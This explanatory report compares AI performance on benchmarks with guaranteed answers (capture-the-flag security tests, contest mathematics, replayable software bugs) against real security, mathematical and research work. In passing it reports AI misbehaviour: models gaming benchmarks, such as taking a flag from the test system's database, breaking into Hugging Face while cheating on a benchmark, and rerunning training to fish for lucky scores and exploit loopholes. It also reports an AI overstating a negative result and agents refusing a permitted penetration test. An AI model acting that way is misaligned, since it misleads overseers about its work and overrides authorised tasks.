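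Reviewers read the notes from 2,000 visits and judged whether the diagnosis and the treatment plan were appropriate. For each, the odds of a favorable judgment were about 1.7 times as high for officers with AI Consult as for the other officers. But the reviewers were judging written notes, which the tool also made more complete, so a well-documented diagnosis may have looked better than an equally good one with little explanation.

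The main measure was treatment failure, which experts judged from each patient's outcome in the two weeks after the visit. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment probably reverses the direction because the two groups weren't spread evenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it.

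The trial therefore left open whether AI Consult makes patients healthier. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Failures were so rare that five per 1,000 would be about a quarter of them. Running GPT-4o cost 4 cents per patient in the trial, so preventing one failure would cost about $8 in computing, if the benefit is real.

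Routine cases leave little room for improvement. About 98 percent of the patients in the comparison group had no treatment failure, because most had illnesses that get better with ordinary care. Even an AI that answered every diagnostic question perfectly could have prevented at most 94 failures in that group. In case conferences, the same AI could show a benefit with every patient. Penda also audits its clinics regularly, and Agweyu and colleagues suggested that the tool might do more good where standards are lower.

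The officers' response to the advice also limited the benefit. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 of them. In 42 it was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 284. Much of the useful advice was therefore not reaching the patients. A stronger model might give better advice than GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best, but the panel already approved of GPT-4o's advice in all but 82 alerts.

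Some benefits would hardly show up in a two-week count of treatment failures. Michigan Public (2026) described a Nairobi clinical officer who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited the AI tool with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, and the child may need surgery. Such cases are rare in primary care, as are the deaths and hospital stays they might lead to. Simulations based on the trial's results suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

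## A weakness is known to exist: capture-the-flag tests

Most of Penda's patients would have recovered whatever the AI advised. Capture-the-flag (CTF) tests have no equivalent of those patients, because every target has a weakness.

In one challenge from the HKCert competition, the player must get past a login page that requires one-time passwords. The player receives the site's source code, with a dummy flag in place of the real one, and can study it before trying anything on the running site. The organisers have left a working username and password in the code and made an error in the part that checks the one-time passwords. A player who spots both can log in and collect the flag.

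That player has five assurances that nobody gives a security tester who examines a company's network:

1. A weakness exists, because the organisers planted it. A real system may contain none that the tester could find, and the tester has to decide when to stop looking.
2. Someone can exploit the weakness in the time allowed. In a real system, an attack may depend on conditions that hardly ever occur together.
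3. The target is small. The HKCert player gets eight files. The source code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, runs to about 176,000 lines.
4. Nobody is defending it. A company may have staff and software that notice an intruder and lock them out.
5. Success is obvious, since the flag either matches or doesn't. A real tester has to judge whether a finding matters and then convince whoever would have to fix it.

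### From 11 minutes to full marks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) introduced what became the standard design for testing language models on capture-the-flag challenges. Its 40 challenges come from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024 and cover cryptography, web security and four other categories. For each challenge, the model gets a description, the files and a computer with common security tools.

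The researchers graded difficulty by first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This is a demanding human baseline because it records only the fastest team. The doctors in SDBench, who had to work without references, set a much easier baseline.

Each Cybench challenge also comes with a script that solves it. Zhang and colleagues added the scripts because many published challenges are impossible to build or solve. A benchmark needs such a check, but the check also removes the dead ends that take up much of a real tester's day.

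In 2024, the best of eight models solved only challenges that the first human team to finish had solved within 11 minutes. It succeeded in most attempts at those and failed every attempt at a harder one, unless the researchers broke the task into guided steps. Difficulty for humans therefore predicted difficulty for AI well, as it seemed to in the small study of Claude on hospital conference quizzes.

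AI had already reached or neared the top score on easier tests. In 2024, AI agents scored 95 percent on InterCode-CTF, a set of school-level challenges. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 46 percent of the challenges in 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's more powerful Mythos Preview had both scored 100 percent, and Anthropic considered the test too easy to be informative about its best models. The set-ups differed, so the exact gains are uncertain. Scores on CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software, rose from under 20 percent to over 85 percent in less than two years, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

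In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, called the public tests "totally saturated" and "useless". The tests can also make unequal models look alike. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which obscured how much better Mythos Preview was at developing attacks.

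### The price of a false alarm

An agent may chase ten weaknesses that don't exist before it finds the flag and still get the same capture-the-flag score as if it had gone straight there. Finding the flag also lets the agent know when to stop. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular, reports that agents from 2025 without such a signal tended to report false positives, exaggerate minor findings and have trouble telling meaningful access from noise.

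An agent can submit a correct flag without finding the weakness the challenge was meant to test. One agent gave up on its target, found an open connection to a database that belonged to the testing system, and copied the flag from there. The open connection was itself a real weakness.

Software maintainers have to read the false alarms. At curl, which has perhaps thirty billion installations, a small team led by Daniel Stenberg reads them. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20 percent of the security reports received in 2025, as of early July, were AI-generated "slop". Only about 5 percent of all reports had described a genuine vulnerability. The project had paid for valid reports since 2019 but stopped at the end of January 2026.

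The low-quality AI reports had almost disappeared by the spring. Stenberg wrote in April 2026 that nearly every report involved AI and that the team was confirming 15 to 16 percent of them as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024. More than four in five reports were therefore already not being confirmed before AI took over writing them.

| Reports about curl | What the curl team confirmed |
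|---|---|
| All security reports, January to early July 2025 | about 5% were vulnerabilities |
| 809 issues from two AI tools, autumn 2025 | about 15% were problems worth fixing |
| All security reports, spring 2026 | 15–16% were vulnerabilities |
| Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos, May 2026 | 1 was a vulnerability |
| 25 reports from Anthropic that the team had assessed by November 2026 | 6 were vulnerabilities |

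The second row comes from Stenberg's weekly email, *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, and counts ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The last row leaves out nine reports still awaiting a decision.

Few of the recently rejected reports described invented flaws. Of the four Mythos findings the team rejected, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about and one was a bug with no effect on security. Stenberg has also complained about AI models that combine options in sequences no real application would use and then treat the odd result as a vulnerability. Working out whether a flaw matters is a large part of security work, but CTF organisers do this for the player when they choose which flaws to plant.

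The yield also depends on the code. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl in the 8 to 10 months before Mythos scanned it, so the easy-to-find flaws were already gone. As with rare diseases, false alarms make up a larger share of reports when real flaws are scarce. Mythos handled part of this well, predicting that the most heavily tested parts of curl were unlikely to contain flaws and listing none there. A CTF has no way to reward a correct report that code contains no flaws.

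The reports have improved, but the workload hasn't fallen. By the middle of 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and each was hundreds of lines long. The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover. Since 26 October, it has handled minor vulnerabilities in public, partly hoping that outsiders will share the work.

### Larger targets

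Other tests give the AI only some of a CTF player's assurances. Wiz Research and Irregular built ten challenges modelled on real break-ins, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine. The researchers then pointed the agents at the domain that hosted all the challenges, without saying where to look. The agents found fewer flags, and each one cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and seldom followed a promising lead far enough. Even so, a success cost no more than about $10, which would hardly discourage an attacker.

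AI agents did worse in a real investigation, in which Wiz was trying to find out how an intruder had got into a customer's system. One agent made about 500 attempts in an hour and found nothing. It looked only at three locations that an earlier scan had turned up. A human investigator ran a much wider scan and found an exposed administration page with a default password in about five minutes. This is a single case, and the agent might have done better with a different starting point, but a capture-the-flag player almost never starts in the wrong place.

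The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, also used planted flaws, but hid them in full-sized programs. In the 2025 final, teams' AI systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had added to real open-source software, including curl and OpenSSL. Stenberg looked up the curl tasks afterwards and thought most of the flaws were straightforward. Several were in code for protocols that the organisers had made up. He suspected that it was harder to pick out the planted flaws from everything else the systems reported, since one commercial tool had recently listed over 600 potential issues in curl's normal code. The organisers' website listed zero vulnerabilities for one curl task. He couldn't tell whether this was an error or a trick question, but a task with nothing to find would have been a useful addition.

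The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. A scoring rule that accepted only the planted flaws would have counted these as false alarms, so this kind of test can understate ability as well as overstate it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested whether models can carry out long attacks on two simulated networks, a corporate one that takes 32 steps to take over and an industrial control system that takes seven. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used per attempt took the models about the same distance further, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off. A model's score therefore depends on how much computing power the tester uses, and a well-funded attacker could get further than the published score suggests.

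These networks still contain a route to the end, and no one actively defends them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concluded that CTFs may be approaching saturation, that passive networks may soon follow, and that future tests should include active defenders.

### Ten professionals and a university network

The closest published comparison with ordinary security work is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Ten professionals and several AI agents had access to about 8,000 machines on the computer science networks of a large research university. The professionals each received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers planted no weaknesses, and they scored each valid finding by its severity and the skill needed to find and exploit it.

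The researchers built ARTEMIS, a scaffold, which is software that lets a language model run commands, keep notes and assign work to other copies of a model. They tested it once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also ran GPT-5 on Cybench, both in ARTEMIS and in an older scaffold, CyAgent.

| Participant | Cybench score | Findings submitted | Valid | Rank out of 15 |
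|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | not tested | 11 | 82% | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 11 | 55% | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | not tested | 7 | 57% | 11 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 7 | 57% | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 5 | 80% | 15 |
| Ten professionals | not tested | 3 to 13 each | 75–100% | 1 to 13 |

On Cybench, the choice of scaffold made almost no difference to GPT-5. On the live network, GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when run in ARTEMIS but came last when run in CyAgent. A CTF is short enough that a model hardly needs notes or a plan, so the test couldn't detect a difference between scaffolds that mattered a great deal over ten hours. The table omits three other agents because they found nothing; two refused the task and one stalled at the start.

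The professionals submitted 71 findings, of which 69 were valid. The five agent runs in the table submitted 41, of which 27 were valid. About one AI report in three was wrong, compared with about one human report in 35. In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported logging in with a default password because the server had returned a success code. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

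A follow-up experiment tested how much it helps to know that a weakness exists. The researchers chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then sent ARTEMIS back to look for each one, with hints that ranged from a detailed description to just the name of the machine. It found every flaw at least once, so it had the technical skill. With the vaguest hints, it rarely found the flaw and often reported something else on the same machine. Lin and colleagues concluded that its main difficulty was recognising a weakness rather than exploiting one. This is good evidence that a CTF leaves out the harder part of the job, although the experiment covered only four flaws and one configuration of one system.

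But the study also contains strong evidence that Cybench had understated what AI could do. GPT-5 in ARTEMIS failed more than half of the Cybench challenges and still did better than half of the professionals. This is probably because contest organisers write puzzles to challenge experts, while the university's weaknesses included outdated software and weak passwords. Although the guarantee that a weakness existed made the test easier than real work, its deliberate difficulty made it harder, because an attacker who needs only one way in will usually look for an easy one.

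Every professional who tested the university network found at least one critical vulnerability, so a weakness was close to guaranteed there as well. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. Both the agents and the professionals benefited from this, so it is hard to say which group it helped more. The participants also had less time than the one or two weeks that most such engagements last.

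### Real flaws in large numbers

The rising CTF scores reflected more than skill at puzzles. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the two companies' systems. Nobody had planted those flaws or told the models that they existed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given reason to expect this ability.

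Stenberg's experience supports this. He thought the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, but he wrote that AI tools find flaws significantly better than any earlier kind of code analyser. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new scanner to report a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was the first flaw the team had rated high severity since 2023. The team brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it, along with 21 less severe ones.

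The largest public record of AI-found flaws comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic has used its strongest models since April 2026 to search important software. By 2 November, the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. The security company VulnCheck sorted the entries by status, and Poireault (2026) reported the count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

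| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The count is good evidence that finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. Patrick Garrity calculated in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates but only 15 fixes in two months. He called the results a "staggering failure". The growing number of duplicates, which give maintainers more to read, supports part of his criticism, because the longer a report waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw.

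The 217 vulnerabilities marked as fixed are much weaker evidence of how many findings were real, because an unrepaired vulnerability is still a vulnerability. Anthropic also updates the ledger only occasionally and in bulk, and Garrity himself had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to the company, twice as many as were marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, pointed out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco, which use Mythos on their own products, can repair what they find without an entry appearing in the ledger. By the end of November, confirmed repairs had reached 629, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

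A better measure of false alarms is the share of findings that are confirmed when someone checks them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reported that external reviewers had examined 6,376 candidates by 2 November and judged 6,009 of them, or 94.2 percent, to be valid. The curl team had accepted far fewer of the findings from Anthropic's scanner, 6 out of 25, or 24 percent. Curl is unusually well tested, and its maintainers may be stricter than a reviewer about what counts as a vulnerability. With the scanner, maintainers also have to do the checking that reviewers had done for earlier reports.

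Selection could also explain some of the difference. The reviewers had seen only about a sixth of the candidates, and if Anthropic sent them the most convincing ones first, the rest will contain a higher share of false alarms. Checking a random sample of the remaining 31,590 would show whether they do.

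## Contest problems and problems nobody had solved

The first problem of the first International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in 1959, asked contestants to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in its lowest terms for every natural number n. The solution takes one line. Since 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1, any number that divides both the top and the bottom must divide 1.

A contestant knows several things about this problem that are not in its statement. The claim is true, because the setters have proved it. The proof is fairly short, because contestants have limited time (today, four and a half hours for three problems), and it can be found with school mathematics. The statement also contains everything the contestant needs and almost nothing else, so an unused condition suggests a mistake in the solution. Players in capture-the-flag competitions have similar assurances. A mathematician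 who meets such a claim in research may not know whether it is true, whether the proof would take one line or 300 pages, or whether anyone has invented the methods it requires.

### Gold medals

In 2022, a theorem-proving model from OpenAI could solve some problems from American high-school contests and two adapted from the IMO. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus then expected AI to win an IMO gold medal in 2032 or 2035, depending on how the site weighted their answers, according to *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*. In July 2025, an OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, and a Google DeepMind model also reached the gold standard. That September, at the world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team.

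It was reasonable to doubt that this success would carry over to research. Contest problems have short solutions, so a model can drop any approach that becomes long. Its training data also probably includes thousands of contest problems that can be solved with the same few methods. Neither advantage helps much with a question that experts have failed to answer for decades.

Early evidence supported the doubters. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not yet released. AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable, a technology news site. When Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt early that year for the hardest problem AI could solve, he called IMO gold "a pretty good baseline".

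### Conjectures that turned out to be false

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every positive ε. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

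A polynomial map uses polynomials to send each point of a space to another point, and its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The Jacobian conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can undo the first. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

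A contest problem asking for a counterexample to either conjecture would have revealed that the conjecture was false. Nobody could reliably have given the AI that hint, because nobody knew that either conjecture was false.

By September, Litt (2026) was writing in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

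### Counting the failures

Famous successes don't show how often AI succeeds. On 1 August, OpenAI announced solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing problems, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1 to 5 percent.

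The most extreme form of selection occurs when a company publishes only the problems its model solved. The model's score on the published problems is then 100 percent, however many others it failed. Ten successes could come from ten attempts or 10,000. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reasonably describes such results as an "existence proof", because they show that AI can solve some important open problems but not what share of attempted problems it solves.

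When the list of problems is fixed in advance, the failures are counted too. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that had no known solution, but a computer program can check any proposed solution. Each model gets four attempts at each problem. According to the same newsletter comment, AI had solved 3 of the 50, mostly less interesting ones. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's older FrontierMath test, where the answers are known.

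The gap between 6 and 88 percent is too large for the missing guarantee alone to explain. The open problems were also selected for difficulty, because mathematicians had already solved the easier ones. Hospital conference cases that baffled the treating doctors are biased toward difficulty in the same way.

For a much larger release on 6 October, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had attempted. It had given an internal model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of those results were full solutions, which is about 6 percent of the problems posed. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. By 10 October, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. That is a far better record than the eight failures out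 of ten in First Proof, but OpenAI chose which results to publish. It also chose the 4,000 problems, so the success rate could differ on another list.

Ranking open problems by how often papers mention them gives a company less say in which problems are counted. In December, djbinder (2026) ranked problems this way in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The count came after the problems were resolved, but the ranking doesn't favour problems because AI solved them, as long as it ignores papers about the solutions. The list also includes the 68 unresolved problems.

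An older estimate gives an idea of how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them remained unresolved a century after someone proposed them. The expected share resolved within t years is then:

1 − 2^(−t/100)

This estimate implies that 0.35 percent of problems would be resolved in half a year, or about a third of one problem in a list of 100. Over the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, it implies 21 problems, which fits djbinder's finding that fewer than 32 were resolved in that period. AI Impacts warned that its sample of remembered conjectures was probably biased, but no plausible bias would raise the half-year figure from a third of a problem to 32.

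Lucky searches for counterexamples don't account for most of the successes, either. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. The prediction that AI would need a guaranteed solution was wrong for mathematics.

### What an open conjecture still provides

An open conjecture has an exact statement, even if no one could find a proof. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) described the new way of doing mathematics as choosing a problem that a well-regarded mathematician liked enough to write down and giving an AI a link to it. The mathematician has already decided what is worth asking and how to ask it.

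Stating an unsolved problem precisely can take a lot of work. Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each for his online list, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved". Some had been solved years earlier without the list recording it, so a problem labelled "open" may already have been solved.

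Success is also easier to recognise in mathematics than in most work. A proof is either valid or not, and 42 percent of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A manager who asks a coding agent to "clean up" a program gives it neither an exact goal nor a way to check the result.

### Fifty physics calculations

AI also does extremely well on precisely stated physics problems. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and able to run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 each. The team initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the experts' solutions.

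Each problem needed a known answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it. One problem adapts a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because known techniques are enough to solve them.

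The team also edited the questions. One contributor asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. The team added a formula for the material's electrical response and numerical values for the other quantities, so the answer would be two numbers. Across the benchmark, the team supplied values for irrelevant quantities as well as relevant ones. The AI still had to work out which to use, whereas a contestant can assume that everything in the question matters.

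No model solved the remaining problem, which gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. The wording was slightly imprecise, and the intended solution didn't strictly meet the stated conditions. One unsolved problem isn't enough to establish that the imprecision caused the failure, particularly as working backwards from a result is often harder than working forwards. But Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers often face imprecise data. They added that researchers reach a concrete calculation late, after choosing a good question and turning it into something they can calculate.

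### Leaving the method or the question open

Two studies of AI research gave models more of that earlier work to do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to invent a way to train a language model after its initial training that would score higher than a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The experiment compared their methods with SDPO, a recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither of the two main models had seen SDPO.

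GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, which is effectively nothing. Both repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A Lean check would reject a false proof, but someone has to repeat an experiment to tell a lucky score from a real improvement.

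*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended test. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas of language models and the other about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given unfamiliar data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments to write a paper on each. The original authors then reviewed Claude's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

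The AI did all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. The authors thought its first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too early and didn't find better ones. In the project on unfamiliar data, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had failed to build could not exist. David Africa, one of the reviewers, wrote that its hypotheses in the other project "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

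| Task | Had people already solved it? | What the AI received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics calculations | Yes | An exact question | 49 of 50 right |
| 100 most-mentioned open problems in mathematics | No | An exact question | 32 resolved in six months, many with AI |
| New training method | Yes | A score to improve | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Two AI research projects | Yes, in unpublished papers | A broad question | Both papers rejected |

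AI solved many of the open conjectures, which nobody had solved before, but did badly in both AI research studies, even though people had already found an answer in each. In mathematics, a guaranteed solution therefore mattered less than the sceptics expected, while an exact statement of the problem may matter more.

The second half of that conclusion is much less certain, because the tasks differed in other ways. The physics problems took experts about a day, while the two unpublished papers had taken months, and no human researchers attempted those projects in six days for comparison. The reviewers knew they were judging papers written by an AI and may have preferred their own approaches, although the AI's own reviewing tools raised many of the same objections. The models also differed. GPT-6 Astra, which did so well in physics, is newer than Opus 4.8, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't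 test Anthropic's strongest model.

A clear numerical goal is sometimes enough for an AI model to succeed at AI research. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the record for quickly training a small image-recognition program to 94 percent accuracy, though it also exploited loopholes in the task. But specifying the method doesn't guarantee success. When Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, the model couldn't match the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra, which appeared to remember the paper from its training, also fell short. So part of the difficulty was making a known idea work, and a more exact question would not have solved that.

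## Bugs kept because they can be replayed

The AI research experiments left open how much an exact statement of the problem matters. Software benchmarks allow closer comparisons. Researchers have run the same model on a collection of bugs before and after removing the unclear ones, and have described the same bug to a model in detail and then in a single sentence. The models scored higher on the clearer tasks in both comparisons. But all of these bugs had already passed a filter that excludes most of the problems programmers deal with.

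### What a bug needs to qualify

A bug is useful in a benchmark only if a computer can replay it. That requires five things, all of which appear in the filtering steps that *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) outlines:

1. Someone fixed the bug, and the project's maintainers merged the fix into the code. This leaves out bugs that nobody managed to track down and those that the maintainers decided to live with.
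2. The fix came with tests. Programmers are less likely to write a test for something that is hard to check automatically, such as a confusing menu.
3. At least one test fails on the old code. A crash that happens once in a thousand runs seldom qualifies, because a test for it would usually pass.
4. The same test passes on the new code.
5. Someone can rebuild the software as it was, with the right version of everything it depends on. A bug that appears only with one customer's data is unlikely to qualify.

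Some collections require more. *Bugs.jar*, a set of Java bugs, also required a written bug report and at least one test that passed before the fix, to check that the fix hadn't broken anything else. The merged fix and its tests supply a reference answer, as the pathologist's diagnosis does in a hospital conference, and cases without one are left out.

*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 projects. Requiring tests removed a large share of them, and requiring a link to a written issue as well cut the pool by nearly a factor of ten. Checking which tasks would run then took 583,809 software builds, or about 26,400 hours of computing. To recover some of the lost cases, *SWE-rebench V2* also generated task descriptions from the pull requests and the fixes. Those descriptions have the same weakness as a hospital case written up after the diagnosis, because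 their source already contains the answer.

### Repair tools and Defects4J

In the early 2010s, software testing researchers commonly used faults planted by hand or generated automatically, because real bugs are hard to extract and reproduce. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) instead offered *Defects4J*, a database of real Java bugs. It became the usual benchmark for automatic repair tools, which look for a change to faulty code that makes all its tests pass. In *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*, Durieux, Martinez and colleagues (2019) found 24 such tools for Java, and researchers had evaluated 22 of them on Defects4J.

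Durieux and colleagues then ran 11 of the tools on 2,141 bugs from five collections, allowing two hours for each attempt.

| Collection | Source of the bugs | Bugs | Bugs for which some tool passed the tests | Attempts that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | Six open-source projects | 395 | 47% | 21% |
| QuixBugs | 40 short programs with one-line bugs | 40 | 30% | 4% |
| IntroClassJava | Student programs | 297 | 21% | 1% |
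| Bugs.jar | Eight Apache projects | 1,158 | 15% | 65% |
| Bears | 72 GitHub projects | 251 | 10% | 53% |

Every collection in the table requires bugs to be replayable, so that requirement can't explain this pattern. Bugs.jar even used the same method as Defects4J to find its bugs, yet the tools did about a third as well on it. Durieux and colleagues offered three explanations: developers had tuned their tools to run smoothly on Defects4J, its creators had made the bugs easier to repair by the way they cleaned up the fixes, or it contained more bugs of the kinds these tools can repair. They thought the tuning was the most likely cause.

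The errors in the last column partly support them. The tools produced a passing change in 13 percent of all attempts on Defects4J and 2 percent on Bugs.jar. Among attempts that ran without an error, the figures are about 16 and 7 percent. Technical errors therefore account for much of the gap, but the tools still did more than twice as well on Defects4J, the collection their developers knew best. This correction is rough, since the larger programs that caused the errors may also have had harder bugs.

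Programmers often include unrelated changes with a repair, so Defects4J uses edited "before" and "after" versions that differ only in the repair. For one bug, Closure-51, this editing left part of the solution in the faulty version. The "before" code contains a method called isNegativeZero, which the original programmer had to write as part of the repair. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

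Passing the tests was also a low standard. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports that three tools found changes that passed the tests for 47 of 224 Defects4J bugs, but that most of these changes were wrong when the researchers read them. The tools also had the failing test to work from. Developers often write that test while fixing the bug, so it often doesn't exist when a user first reports the bug. In *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair*, Just, Parnin and colleagues (2018) argued that a realistic evaluation needs tests like those a developer would have in practice.

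### From 93,139 pull requests to 300 tasks

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark of this kind for language models. The model receives a project's entire code and an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), who introduced the benchmark in *SWE-bench*, took their tasks from 12 popular Python projects because such projects tend to be better maintained and more thoroughly tested. The table shows what remained after each filter, in total and for three of the projects.

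| Stage | All 12 projects | Django | Matplotlib | Flask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | 93,139 | 16,914 | 16,545 | 2,434 |
| Merged, linked to an issue, and changed the tests | 11,407 | 2,880 | 1,057 | 107 |
| Ran successfully, with a test that failed before the fix and passed after it | 2,294 | 850 | 184 | 11 |
| Share that became tasks | 2.5% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

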